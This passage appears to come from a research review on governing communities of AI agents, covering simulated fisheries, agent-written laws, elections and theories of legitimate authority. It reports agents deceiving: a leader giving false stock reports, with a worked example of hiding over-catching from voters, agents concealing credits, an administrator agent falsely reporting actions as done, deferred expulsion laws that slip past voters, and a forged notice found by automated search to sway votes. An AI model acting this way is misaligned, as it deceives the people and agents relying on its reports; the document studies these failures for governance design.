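Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points. About three-quarters of the lead's effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so the appointment seems to have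 worked mainly by ensuring that some agent did these things. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not reliably work, and neither did requiring coders to refer concerns to the manager.

The results varied by task. On a news recommender, the lead alone helped inconsistently. The lead and document together brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. When writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command scored higher on ethics than a single consultant.

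All the models in the study were versions of Claude, so the leads, like Seymour Cash, shared a model with the agents around them. The difference may be that a safety lead had a specific task with a result it could test, whereas Cash mostly had to judge requests from an agent trying to please customers. But each team shared one goal, unlike a community of agents with different owners. The lead could correct other agents' work but not expel them, and the experiments did not test what would happen if it misused its position. The evidence therefore supports appointing a governing agent with one clear duty more strongly than it supports giving that agent general power over members.

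### Whether re-election holds a leader to account

Regular elections let members judge a leader's conduct and impose consequences, two of the powers in Bovens's definition of accountability, whether or not agents' votes can give anyone a right to rule. They also let members remove a leader without the host's help. But members can judge only what they know about, and in AgentElect much of their information comes from the leader.

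One competitive leader with permission to deceive gave a false report after the agents had together tried to take 144 tons of fish from a lake that held 100. The leader listed the catches correctly but claimed that the fish had doubled to 200 tons before the harvest, leaving 56. In the simulation, the fish breed after the harvest, so there were none left to breed. Faulkner and colleagues interpret the report as an attempt to falsely reassure the group, but the model may have confused the order of events.

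Voters have some protection against this kind of claim, because their memories record the true stock at the start of each month. A leader cannot hide the lake's depletion for long, but it may be able to hide its own role in it. Suppose the lake starts one month with 100 tons and the next with 60. If the growth factor was 2, the agents caught 70 tons. If it was 1.2, they caught only 50, which is the sustainable amount in an average month. A leader that took 26.25 tons while the other seven took 6.25 each could report a catch of 6.25 for itself and blame poor breeding. Its figures would be consistent with the stock the voters remember, so they could not detect the false report without another source for the growth factor or the catches.

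Rival candidates could expose the lie in a later cycle, once they see the earlier harvest figures, and that prospect may discourage some leaders from lying. But in Faulkner and colleagues' clearest example of public criticism, the leader is the one criticizing a member. A prosocial leader asked a member that had caught 10 tons to explain itself, and the member replied that it would keep putting itself first "as long as the rules are loose". Elections would hold leaders to account better if someone other than the leader reported the figures, as the Mayor does in GovSim. On the camera forum, the host or an auditor with access to the logs could publish the number of bans and successful complaints before each vote.

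Even well-informed agents might vote for other reasons. Each AgentElect group ran on a single model, but a real community would probably have several. In an election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), some agents labelled as GPT models asked one another to vote together against a Qwen candidate. At least one agent objected and called for a leader who would represent the whole group. If agents vote by model family, a leader whose family has enough votes could be re-elected despite a poor record.

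Agents re-elected a leader in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together online. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a summary written by a language model that may contain errors, the agents first elected DeepSeek-V3.2 in a runoff after a three-way tie. It chose to build a text-based game. The game needed four rounds of urgent repairs, several of which introduced new faults. The agents then re-elected DeepSeek-V3.2 by nine votes to none, and a rival candidate voted for it. They may have judged that the leader was not to blame for the faults, but a unanimous vote after a troubled project is weak evidence that they examined its record closely.

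*AIs finetune their own leader a barking simpleton* reports that when the Village's organisers later asked a group of agents to train their own leader, the agents narrowed the role. GPT-5.5 defined the leader as little more than a tool for delegating tasks, and Opus 4.7 suggested using a model so small that it could hardly have operated the Village's software. Such a leader would have little power to abuse, but it could not govern much either.

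Re-election can also come too late to hold governing agents accountable, because they can act quickly and some of the harm they do is permanent. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents can write binding rules for the fishery, including rules that remove members. In AgentElect, the entire lake was usually lost in the first month under the fixed competitive leaders, so an elected leader that did the same would never have faced a second vote.

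## How agent communities write and pass rules

An elected leader can do a lot of damage before the next election. Rules that bind every member, including the leader, offer more protection if the community can agree on them. Members make a proposed rule binding by voting for it, which is called *ratification*. Moltbook's host wrote its rules without such a vote, but in several experiments the agents have written and ratified their own.

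### From draft to binding law

In the fishery with elected leaders, nobody had to follow the winner's quota. Gregory Rehm changed this in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, which introduced a version of the game called GovSim-SelfGovern. Its five agents write laws as short computer programs, and the game's software enforces them. A round runs as follows:

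1. Each agent chooses how much to catch, and the group then discusses possible rules.
2. Any agent may draft one law in the programming language Python. A law can change catch limits, penalties, agents' savings and a shared treasury, and it can expel members.
3. A sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the game, runs the draft once. It rejects laws that break the game's basic limits, for example by creating resources from nothing. The author gets up to two attempts to fix a rejected draft.
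4. Voters see the law's name and author, a one-sentence summary written by the same model that plays the agents, and a preview listing what the test run changed. They do not see the code.
5. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

This removes any argument about whether a member has broken a rule, but the software follows the code even where it differs from what its author intended. One law was described as a fair lottery for places in the group, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. Another was supposed to top up the savings of poor agents, but its author forgot to make the code take the money from the treasury. It passed the sandbox test because no agent was poor at the time. The software would cancel any payment that fell due, because the payment created money from nothing.

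### Abundance and scarcity

Each agent needs seven tons of fish a round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game for good. As in the original fishery, a full lake can sustain a catch of half its capacity. Rehm compared three settings:

- **Abundant.** The lake holds 100 tons and can supply 50 a round, well above the 35 that five agents need.
- **Strained.** Capacity falls to 65 tons, which supplies 32.5 a round. All five can survive for 12 rounds only if they save enough of the early surplus.
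- **Fatal.** Capacity falls to 56 tons, which supplies 28 a round. That is enough for four agents, so fishing alone cannot keep all five alive.

The main measure was intact survival, meaning that the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. The name is misleading because expulsions do not count against a community. One that expels four of its five members can still score as intact. Each figure below comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

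| Setting | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Law-making appeared to help only when fish were plentiful, and even that result is uncertain. The difference has a p-value of .035 on its own, but .211 after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. The effect also varied by model. With law-making, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

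Rehm then tried three changes in the fatal setting. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised intact survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. Starting the treasury with 100 tons, which the agents had to pass laws to distribute, also raised it to 27.5%. However, all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions, while 10 of the 11 with the 100-ton reserve kept all five agents.

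The third change made one agent a dictator that could enact any valid law without a vote. Intact survival reached 15.0%, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and all six successes came from two of the eight models. Dictators rarely drafted useful laws, so removing the vote helped little. They enacted about three laws per run, compared with more than ten in the groups that reasoned at length.

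### Why expulsion laws failed

In the fatal setting, a group without a reserve has to lose a member. The agents understood this and drafted expulsion laws, but they usually voted them down. Across all three settings, the ordinary law-making groups made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits and 23.4% of proposed welfare laws. Expulsion laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, and 1.6% of these expulsion laws passed.

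Expulsion laws did better when the preview showed no expulsions. The sandbox tests a law against the lake's current state, so if a law expels members only once the stock falls below some level, the preview shows no expulsions while the stock is higher. In one game with extended reasoning, agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B passed such a law by five votes to none, with a preview that listed all five as active members. Two rounds later the law removed four of them, and the run counted as a success.

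Rehm tested this effect by replaying one real law in 2,382 votes. The law suspended any agent that could not meet its needs once the fish stock fell to a set threshold. When the threshold was high, the suspension happened during the sandbox test, and the preview showed which agent was suspended. When it was low, the law would take effect only in a later crisis, and the preview showed no effects. Models approved the law 8.3% of the time when the preview identified the suspended agent and 54.7% of the time when it showed no effects.

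Most voters had noticed what the deferred law would do, and two-thirds mentioned the removal in their stated reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80% mentioned it, and 35.4% still voted for the law. Rehm also tested a matching law that helped the struggling agent instead of removing it. Approval was 51.9 percentage points lower for removal than for help when the preview named the victim, but only 8.3 points lower when the removal was deferred.

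Part of this gap may be sensible. Changing the threshold changes the law as well as the preview, since a crisis that triggers the lower threshold might never come. Agents enacted 66 deferred expulsion laws across all the full games, and in only 24 cases did the run later remove anyone. A voter can reasonably accept a chance of expulsion while rejecting a certain one. A follow-up experiment separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim:

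| | Immediate removal | Deferred removal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 15.0% approved | 55.0% approved |
| Victim named | 9.3% approved | 33.0% approved |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than naming its victim did. Naming the victim of a deferred removal reduced approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when the victim was another agent.

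Authors protected themselves in the same way. Of the 701 laws that could expel members, 689 had no names in their code, so an author often learned from the preview whom the law would expel. In the fatal setting without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own bill 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, but 19% of the time when it also listed the author. Extended reasoning raised these figures to 94% and 39%.

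### Power over the ballot

Small changes to the instructions for a vote could matter as much as the law itself. In another 5,760 votes, Rehm asked models to decide on a law expelling one named agent, sometimes adding a short note to the instructions. In the fatal setting, models accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time with no note, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note about self-interest. The 91% is probably an upper limit, because the note about duty also endorsed expulsion and promised a reward for sacrifice.

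A due-process note, which said that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, lowered approval for expelling another agent from 50% to 22.5%, averaged over the three settings. Approval fell by only about 10 points when voters were told that the expelled agent would not survive. The proposed law met none of the due-process conditions, so many voters may simply have been applying the stated rule. Even so, the result suggests that a host can protect members better with a stated procedure than with an appeal to sympathy. More than 90% of voters reported an ethical concern under every version of the note, so reminding them of the harm would probably add little.

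Whoever designs the ballot has power over which laws pass. In most agent communities this will be the host, which decides what the preview tests, whether it names the people affected and who writes the summary. The host could get an unpopular law passed without tampering with any votes. Members have some of this power too, since a member who writes a law can attach a condition that happens to be false on voting day.

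Outsiders could also try to influence the vote. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an expulsion in the abundant setting. The search produced a forged official correction claiming that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support afterwards. This message raised approval from 3 votes in 40 to 37 in 40. The test covered only one model and a message tailored to it, but letting unverified notices appear beside a ballot is clearly risky.

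A better preview would test a law against several possible futures. Suppose the camera forum votes on a rule that suspends high-volume sellers whenever the site is busy. The rule would suspend nobody if tested on a quiet afternoon, but testing it against the busiest day of the previous month would produce a list of accounts, which the host could send to their owners before the vote. This would bring back the problem of self-interested voting, since members could reject a fair rule because it would affect them. For expulsions, that seems the smaller risk, because members who know a rule will affect them can at least contest it.

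### Five towns with a constitution

GovSim-SelfGovern isolates one decision at a time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom and observed them for 15 days in five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. The agents had different jobs and needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out. They could steal, punch and commit arson, although the rules banned all three.

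Every town started with the same five-article constitution, which required agents to take part in public decisions and allowed them to amend the text. A proposal needed the support of 70% of all agents to pass, and the proposer automatically counted as a yes vote.

| Town | Voting | New constitutional articles | Crime | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | None | 10 |
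| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 | High throughout | 10 |
| Mixed | Most votes of any town, close to 55% in favour | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | High until everyone died, within four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 | Very low | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini agents submitted proposals, but none of them voted, although the constitution called non-participation a breach of civic duty. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press article, reports that the agents failed to earn enough credits for energy and all died in less than a week. A community whose members may not vote needs a fallback, such as a default rule or a person who can act when nothing passes.

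Passing many rules did not guarantee good behaviour either. The Gemini town added 12 articles to its constitution while crime kept rising. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. An audit found 18 cases of agents telling others that they had no credits when their accounts showed otherwise. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether agents obeyed the articles they had added.

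The towns also depended on an agent that the residents could not see. This "Town Hall Administrator" reviewed each proposal for clarity and duplication, then carried out those that passed, including decisions to create or expel an agent. In the mixed town, the town hall marked a proposal for a new resident called Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. A resident of that town also announced that a new article was in force after residents had voted it down. Members of a real community would need a reliable public register of which rules have passed and whether the host has put them into effect.

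Agents in the Grok town made about 25 explicit vote-buying offers, but the audit confirmed only two completed trades across all five towns.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents named Flora and Mira committed most of the crimes. According to Huxiu, the other residents proposed to expel both of them. Flora voted against the proposal, but Mira cast the decisive fourth vote for it in a 4–1 result. This is a single case, but it differs from the self-protective voting that Rehm found.

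### What near-unanimity shows

Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, and the Claude town's rate was well above that, at 98%. They also say the large number of votes suggests active participation. The voting rule makes both interpretations less certain.

The 98% figure measures agreement only among agents who voted before the count stopped. With ten agents and an automatic yes from the proposer, a proposal passed as soon as six others had supported it. Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so voting on many proposals probably ended at the sixth yes, with up to three agents yet to vote. If those three had always disagreed, true support would have been 70%. That is an extreme assumption, since opponents were free to vote early and only about seven of the 332 votes were against.

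The instructions told agents to weigh proposals critically and not to vote for everything, but they also listed getting proposals accepted as a way to restore "influence", one of the needs each agent had to maintain. This gave agents a reason to propose things that others would accept.

The simplest explanation may be that all ten agents ran on the same model. Ten copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 will tend to find the same arguments convincing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with separate interests. Approval was far lower in the mixed town, which had the same jobs and rules. But that town also had far more crime and lost most of its residents, so the mix of models may not explain all of the difference.

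A host could find out more by keeping every vote open for a fixed time and occasionally submitting a proposal that is plainly bad for the members. If that proposal also passes with 98% approval, the host can learn very little about the other proposals from their approval rate.

### A charter drafted by residents' agents

Interest in agent societies goes back at least to Project Sid, which Altera published in 2024. According to Huxiu, 30 agents in a Minecraft village settled into 15 occupations, such as farmer and guard. The division of labour became unstable when researchers removed the component that let agents infer each other's goals. Akkil and colleagues class Project Sid's governance as "soft norms", in contrast to their own towns, where votes could have irreversible effects.

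In June 2026, agents with real owners took part in a trial at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in California where several hundred people lived for up to a month. In its announcement, Edge Esmeralda (2026) asked whether personal agents could help a real community "deliberate, coordinate, and govern better". Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* later reported that residents had used 239 agents, mostly for practical things such as finding events. One resident built a forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution".

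Huxiu goes beyond the evidence in saying that the agents drafted this charter together of their own accord. The whole trial involved 239 agents, but Cosmos Institute doesn't report how many of them worked on the charter, or any vote to adopt it. The charter was a draft, not a set of rules. Huxiu also describes two apparently separate agents on the forum whose replies came from the same account. To vote on the charter, the forum would first have had to decide who counted as a member.

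In a system called Simocracy, agents came closer to making real decisions about money. Residents created 82 AI personas, each with its own values and style of speaking, to judge 35 funding proposals. Each participating persona estimated how much good additional money would do, and a formula used the estimates to allocate ten awards of $1,000. The projects included 3D-printing supplies, a sauna and a study of trauma. One owner said their persona voted "pretty much how I would have", while another owner corrected one of their persona's votes.

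The owners did not confirm the final allocation before it went on the public record. Cosmos Institute considers this a gap and says such a system needs confirmation by the people represented and rules for correction, withdrawal and appeal. The newsletter Nodes Digest called the result a pile of recommendations that no agent had the standing to enact. Where agents represent owners, ratification may therefore need two steps, with the agents choosing a proposal and their owners confirming it. Owners who have to confirm every minor rule will probably stop reading the rules, so owner confirmation makes most sense for decisions about money, membership and voting rules.

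### How far to trust simulated societies

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, which have serious weaknesses, starting with the small number of runs. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the table of towns is a poor guide to how any company's current agents would govern.

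The researchers also gave their agents personalities that shaped the laws. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed an "inaction tax" on agents that did too little. Flora's instructions were to push for taxes and penalties, and they included the view that the economy should "punish inaction", though Akkil and colleagues describe the early proposals as spontaneous. The idea for the tax came largely from the prompt, but we may still learn something about the agents from their votes for it.

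*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) shows how common such problems are. It reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers. The researchers gave the simulations' instructions to six recent models, which correctly guessed what the study was testing in 65.2% of cases and judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered agents towards a particular result. When the researchers reran five experiments with the problems corrected, four of the original findings weakened or disappeared. In a simulation of fake news, for example, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56% to 33% once the prompt no longer told them to show confirmation bias.

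The two kinds of simulation in this section have different weaknesses. Only 10.5% of the games about shared resources, such as the fishery, hid their purpose from most of the models. A model that recognises a test of cooperation may cooperate because it thinks it should. Of the open-ended societies, 87.5% hid their purpose, but only 37.5% avoided steering the agents. The review contained just ten open-ended societies, so their percentages are rough.

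*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its standards to claims about human society and exempts studies of how a group of machines behaves. That exemption is a good defense of the simulations, because someone who wants to govern agents doesn't need them to resemble people. Prompted personalities are also less of a flaw here, because owners and hosts will write instructions for real agents too, so hosts need to know whether one added sentence can change a vote on expulsion.

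The estimate of steering is uncertain because the models' judgements agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. The models often flagged personality descriptions that the reviewers considered legitimate.

These replies do not fully solve the problem of recognition. The simulated agents need to resemble deployed agents, and a model may vote differently when it knows it is playing a game than when its owner could lose money. Rehm's ballots said that the victim would be "REMOVED from the game", so the models could tell that it was one. But they saw similar wording whether the removal was immediate or deferred, so recognition does not easily explain why approval rose from 8% to 55%. Recognition could more easily have affected the overall level of approval.

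For this reason, the ballot experiments deserve more weight than the accounts of whole towns. They compare almost identical votes across eight models, although the main result comes from a single law and needs repeating with others. The best next test would use agents whose owners have something at stake. Cosmos Institute wants to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human ratification, and a mix of the two.

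## What could make an agent's authority legitimate

A vote can make a rule binding, and a host can appoint an agent to enforce it, but neither settles whether the agent has a right to govern. People may obey the agent because they believe it has that right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls *de facto* authority, but their obedience doesn't settle the question either. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) found in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

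Suppose the camera forum bans the sale of equipment the seller does not yet own. A dealer's assistant advertises six lenses the dealer only plans to buy. The administrator expels the assistant permanently, and the dealer loses its ratings and sales history. Everyone agrees on the facts, so the only question is whether the administrator had the right to expel anyone.

At the least, that right means the administrator does no wrong by closing the account. It could also mean, more strongly, that the dealer now has a duty to accept the decision and would act wrongly by registering a second assistant under another name. Philosophers have offered three main kinds of grounds for such a right that bear on this case: consent, good results and fair procedure.

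### Consent

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right not to have others impose duties on them, and only their own consent can waive it.
2. The dealer consented to the forum's rules, and to their enforcement by the administrator, when it joined.
3. The administrator may therefore expel the dealer's assistant under those rules.

The philosophers A. John Simmons and Leslie Green defend the first premise, which goes back to John Locke. The second premise is harder to defend, because few members of any site expressly agree to each rule, and their consent is mostly tacit. Simmons accepts tacit consent only if everyone understands the act as consent, it is clear how and when to perform it, consenting is easy, and the consequences of refusing are not too harmful.

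David Hume doubted that living in a country could meet such a standard. He compared a citizen to someone whom others had carried onto a ship, and who could escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. A forum comes closer to meeting the standard than a state does, because a dealer can leave on the first day without losing anything. After three years of collecting ratings, the dealer has much more to lose. That may not cancel consent, since people who buy health insurance because they fear being uninsured still owe the premiums. But it does make staying harder to interpret as agreement.

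Changes to the rules are a bigger problem for agent communities. Moltbook's host rewrote instruction files that members' agents downloaded automatically. An owner's inaction does not count as accepting a change the owner never saw.

It is also unclear whose consent counts. The case for counting the owners' consent is that agents act for them and have no stake of their own. The dealer, for example, loses the sales, while the assistant can do something else. Lazar (2024) takes a similar view in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He thinks social relations with bots still reduce to relations with the people who design or deploy them, though he adds that generative AI may change this.

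The case for treating agents as a source of legitimacy is that the administrator governs them. It decides what they can post and whom they can deal with, often without their owners noticing. If some agents have interests of their own, an owner's agreement alone cannot waive those interests, whether or not the law treats agents as persons. Nobody has established that current agents have such interests.

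Even if they do, the agents' consent would be weak evidence of legitimacy. In Rehm's ballot experiments, a short note about duty led most models to accept their own expulsion. An assistant also usually cannot leave a forum without its owner's permission, so staying does not show that it consents, as Hume argued about a passenger carried onto a ship while asleep. Owners' consent is therefore the better basis for now, though an agent's objection may still be the first sign that a rule harms its owner. The host should check that the owner authorised the assistant to join, because the assistant may have accepted the terms on its own.

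### One owner with sixty votes

No community can get every member's agreement to every rule, so most would rely on majority votes. Counting agents then gives power to whoever runs the most of them. Suppose the forum has 100 agents. One company runs 60, and 40 small dealers run one each. The company proposes to expel a small dealer's assistant, and the other owners all object:

| Voting rule | For | Against | Result |
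|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per agent, simple majority | 60 | 40 | Expelled |
| One vote per agent, 70% needed | 60 | 40 | Not expelled |
| One vote per owner, simple majority | 1 | 40 | Not expelled |

Under the first rule, the company wins every vote, although the small dealers make up almost 98% of the owners. The 70% threshold protects the dealer in this case, but it lets the company block anything the others propose. This would have been a practical problem on Moltbook, where the average person had registered dozens of agents.

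Giving each owner one vote works only if the host knows who the owners are. In *Governance by Design*, a proposal for governing agent societies, Ruan (2026) identifies weak protection against fake identities as a major gap. Weighting votes by money avoids the need to count identities, but it favours the rich. MoltDAO, an experimental project Ruan describes, uses this method and lets people and agents vote with digital dollars.

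Quadratic voting is a compromise in which casting *n* votes takes *n*² credits, so each extra vote takes more credits than the last. The company would need 3,600 credits to cast 60 votes from one account, but only 60 credits to cast one vote from each of 60 accounts. Ruan notes that attackers have used multiple identities in this way at Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme.

Even agents with different owners may not vote independently if they run on the same model, as the near-unanimous votes in the Claude town suggested. Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated votes contain. If *n* votes have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

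*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. With 60 votes and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 9.

Each of the 60 owners has a separate stake in the outcome, so they still deserve more than two votes between them. But a large majority may reflect how one developer trained its model more than what the owners want. The host could check by asking a random sample of owners how they would have voted. If many disagree with their own assistants, the vote does not express the owners' consent.

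### Results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority can be legitimate without consent if it serves the people under it. His "service conception", applied to the forum, gives this argument:

1. Members already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as avoiding fraud and keeping buyers' trust.
2. They will act on those reasons better by following the administrator's decisions than by judging each case themselves.
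3. In these matters, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. The administrator therefore has authority over the members in these matters.

Raz called the second premise the "normal justification thesis" and the third the "independence condition". *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates them with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who does not care about toys may still be bound by the ban, because the club runs better if the board manages the marina. For Raz, the board's rule also replaces the member's own reasons for and against the toys, rather than being one more reason to weigh against them.

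By this argument, an administrator's authority depends on its competence, whether or not it was elected. In the fishery simulations, a fixed prosocial leader usually did better than elected leaders, so on results alone the fixed leader would have the stronger claim to authority.

However, the authority Raz describes is piecemeal, so being good at detecting fraud does not give an agent general power over a community. The administrator might have authority over a beginner who cannot recognise a forged serial number, but not over an expert who spots forgeries more reliably than it does. It might have none over prices, if it matters more that sellers set their own.

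The reasons that count include moral ones, such as the expelled dealer's reason not to take money for lenses it may never obtain. If dealers who accept the administrator's decisions follow such reasons better, the argument covers this expulsion, even if the dealer gains nothing by leaving the forum. It would not cover an expulsion meant to protect the host's own lens business, because Raz also required an authority's directives to be based on reasons that apply to its subjects.

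Members also need a way to know whether the administrator meets the test. Placani stresses that Raz's account requires subjects to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, and doubts that they always can. On the forum, members would need to know how often the administrator expels honest sellers and how often it misses dishonest ones, and compare those rates with their own record. Moltbook published no log that would have let anyone calculate such rates. Even with good figures, members may be unable to say how much extra accuracy would justify giving up their own judgement.

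The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a more basic objection. A client may make more money by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no right to demand obedience. Raz replied that someone can have a duty to follow an authority's directives even if the authority has no matching right to rule. That reply helps less with an expulsion, where the administrator imposes a penalty and expects everyone to respect it.

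*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test also fails to identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible, and he modified parts of it. The test still seems useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to judge. A host could cite its administrator's results to justify letting it handle suspected fraud, but would need another argument for letting it permanently expel people's assistants.

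### Procedure and public justification

Lazar thinks that good results are never enough to justify governing, outside rare emergencies. His argument, in outline, is this:

1. Whoever governs a community decides its norms and settles disputes about right and wrong, which places the ruler above the ruled.
2. That is compatible with treating people as equals only if they can limit the ruler's power and are the source of it.
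3. A governing power must therefore serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the community's democratic authorisation.

Lazar calls these the questions of *what*, *how* and *who*. He argues that the Facebook Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, fails only on *who*. He considers its decisions often reasonable and its procedures excellent, but its power comes from Facebook's own choice to create it. The camera forum's administrator would fail for the same reason if the host alone appointed it.

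The *how* question involves five values. For the dealer's expulsion, they would require roughly the following:

- **Authorship.** The forum published the ban on selling unowned equipment in advance, and members had a chance to influence it.
- **Transparency.** The dealer can find out which rule the administrator applied, and how.
- **Consistency.** The company with 60 assistants would receive the same penalty for the same conduct.
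- **Accountability.** Someone answers for the decision if it was an abuse of power.
- **Resistibility.** Members can still protest or refuse to cooperate when the formal routes fail.

Lazar includes the last because software can make disobedience impossible. Instead of expelling anyone for this offence, the forum could block any listing without proof of purchase. No dealer could then break the rule, but someone would still have chosen it. Members might not notice that it exists, because a filter can work in secret, unlike a law, which has to be public to guide people's behaviour.

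Language models create a further difficulty because they often apply broad standards learned in training, which leave more to the judge's discretion than precise rules do. Human institutions make up for this by choosing trustworthy officials and holding them individually to account, but both are hard to do with an AI administrator.

The host can reply that the forum is its private business, and that a shopkeeper can refuse a customer without holding a vote. Lazar accepts that people may properly decide some matters alone, so the disagreement is about whether running the forum is one of them. The comparison with a shop is reasonable if the dealer can choose among ten similar forums, but much weaker if most of the trade in used cameras happens on this one.

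In *Digital constitutionalism* (2016), legal scholar Nicolas Suzor proposes judging platforms by rule-of-law values, including transparency, predictability, procedural fairness and consent. A private host could meet this standard without holding elections. In *The responsibilities of platforms*, Suzor reviewed the terms of service of 15 large English-language social media platforms and found that every one gave the owner broad, unfettered discretion.

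This also weakens the argument from consent. If the dealer agreed to terms allowing expulsion at any time for any reason, its consent was real but gave it no protection. Permanent expulsion seems to require at least a published rule, a predictable penalty and a fair hearing, even where a host has good reason to refuse to hold elections.

**Implicit feudalism.** Nathan Schneider, who studies online communities, argues that few of them meet even this minimum because of "implicit feudalism", a cultural and technical bias towards communities whose administrators have nearly unlimited power. His essay *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), written for the University of Colorado Boulder, describes a neighbourhood garden club whose members turn to formal rules when they have a conflict. Most online communities have nothing similar.

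*Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* says that competition is the main check on these administrators and that the companies that own the platforms have absolute power over them. It also suggests that users may be learning to distrust their ability to govern themselves. In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider extends this to politics, arguing that such habits make people more tolerant of authoritarian leaders. This much larger claim needs separate evidence.

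Moltbook fits the pattern closely, since its founder owned the site and made his own agent its moderator. An agent given an ordinary administrator's account gets all of that account's powers, even if nobody has considered whether it should have them. Competition would restrain such an agent only if members could leave without losing much. The dealer cannot take its ratings to another forum unless both hosts allow it.

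### Whether people accept the decision

Hosts also care about perceived legitimacy, because people who accept an institution's authority are more likely to comply with decisions they dislike. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested how perceived legitimacy varies with who makes the decision. They showed 93 US Facebook users four moderation decisions each, about posts drawn from a set of nine that people had strongly disagreed about in an earlier survey. The researchers chose at random whether each post stayed up, but told each participant that one decision came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from an expert panel and one from a jury of users.

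Participants rated each decision on satisfaction, trust and fairness, and on whether Facebook should use the process and give it authority. Their answers formed a score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. The other differences, including the panels' lead of about one point over contractors, were too uncertain to support a conclusion. The researchers had expected juries to score highest.

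At the end, participants compared the four processes directly:

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

About half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, but a third trusted it least. Many who doubted it thought it could not understand context. Some supporters trusted it only under certain conditions, such as fair design or the chance to appeal to a person.

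Whether participants agreed with the decision affected the score much more than who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement changed the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between expert panels and algorithms. A host could therefore raise its administrator's perceived legitimacy by expelling unpopular members. If most of the forum dislikes the dealer, a survey might show strong support for an expulsion that broke the forum's rules.

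The ranking also differs from Lazar's view of authority, since participants rated expert panels highest and he uses an expert panel as his example of a body without authority. The two are compatible, because the ranking shows what people accept, while Lazar's view is about who has a right to govern.

The experiment is a limited guide to agent communities. Its participants were bystanders who had lost nothing, and the algorithms they had in mind in 2022 could not discuss a decision the way current language models can. A more relevant test would be to survey owners about the expulsion of their own assistants. A host would learn less from asking the assistants, because a sentence in their instructions could change their answers.

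### Sixteen institutions for agent societies

An administrator that writes the rules, applies them and hears complaints about itself has few limits on its power. Ruan's proposal would divide these jobs among separate institutions. It builds on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society has to do four things: obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into the same four parts, which produces 16 institutions.

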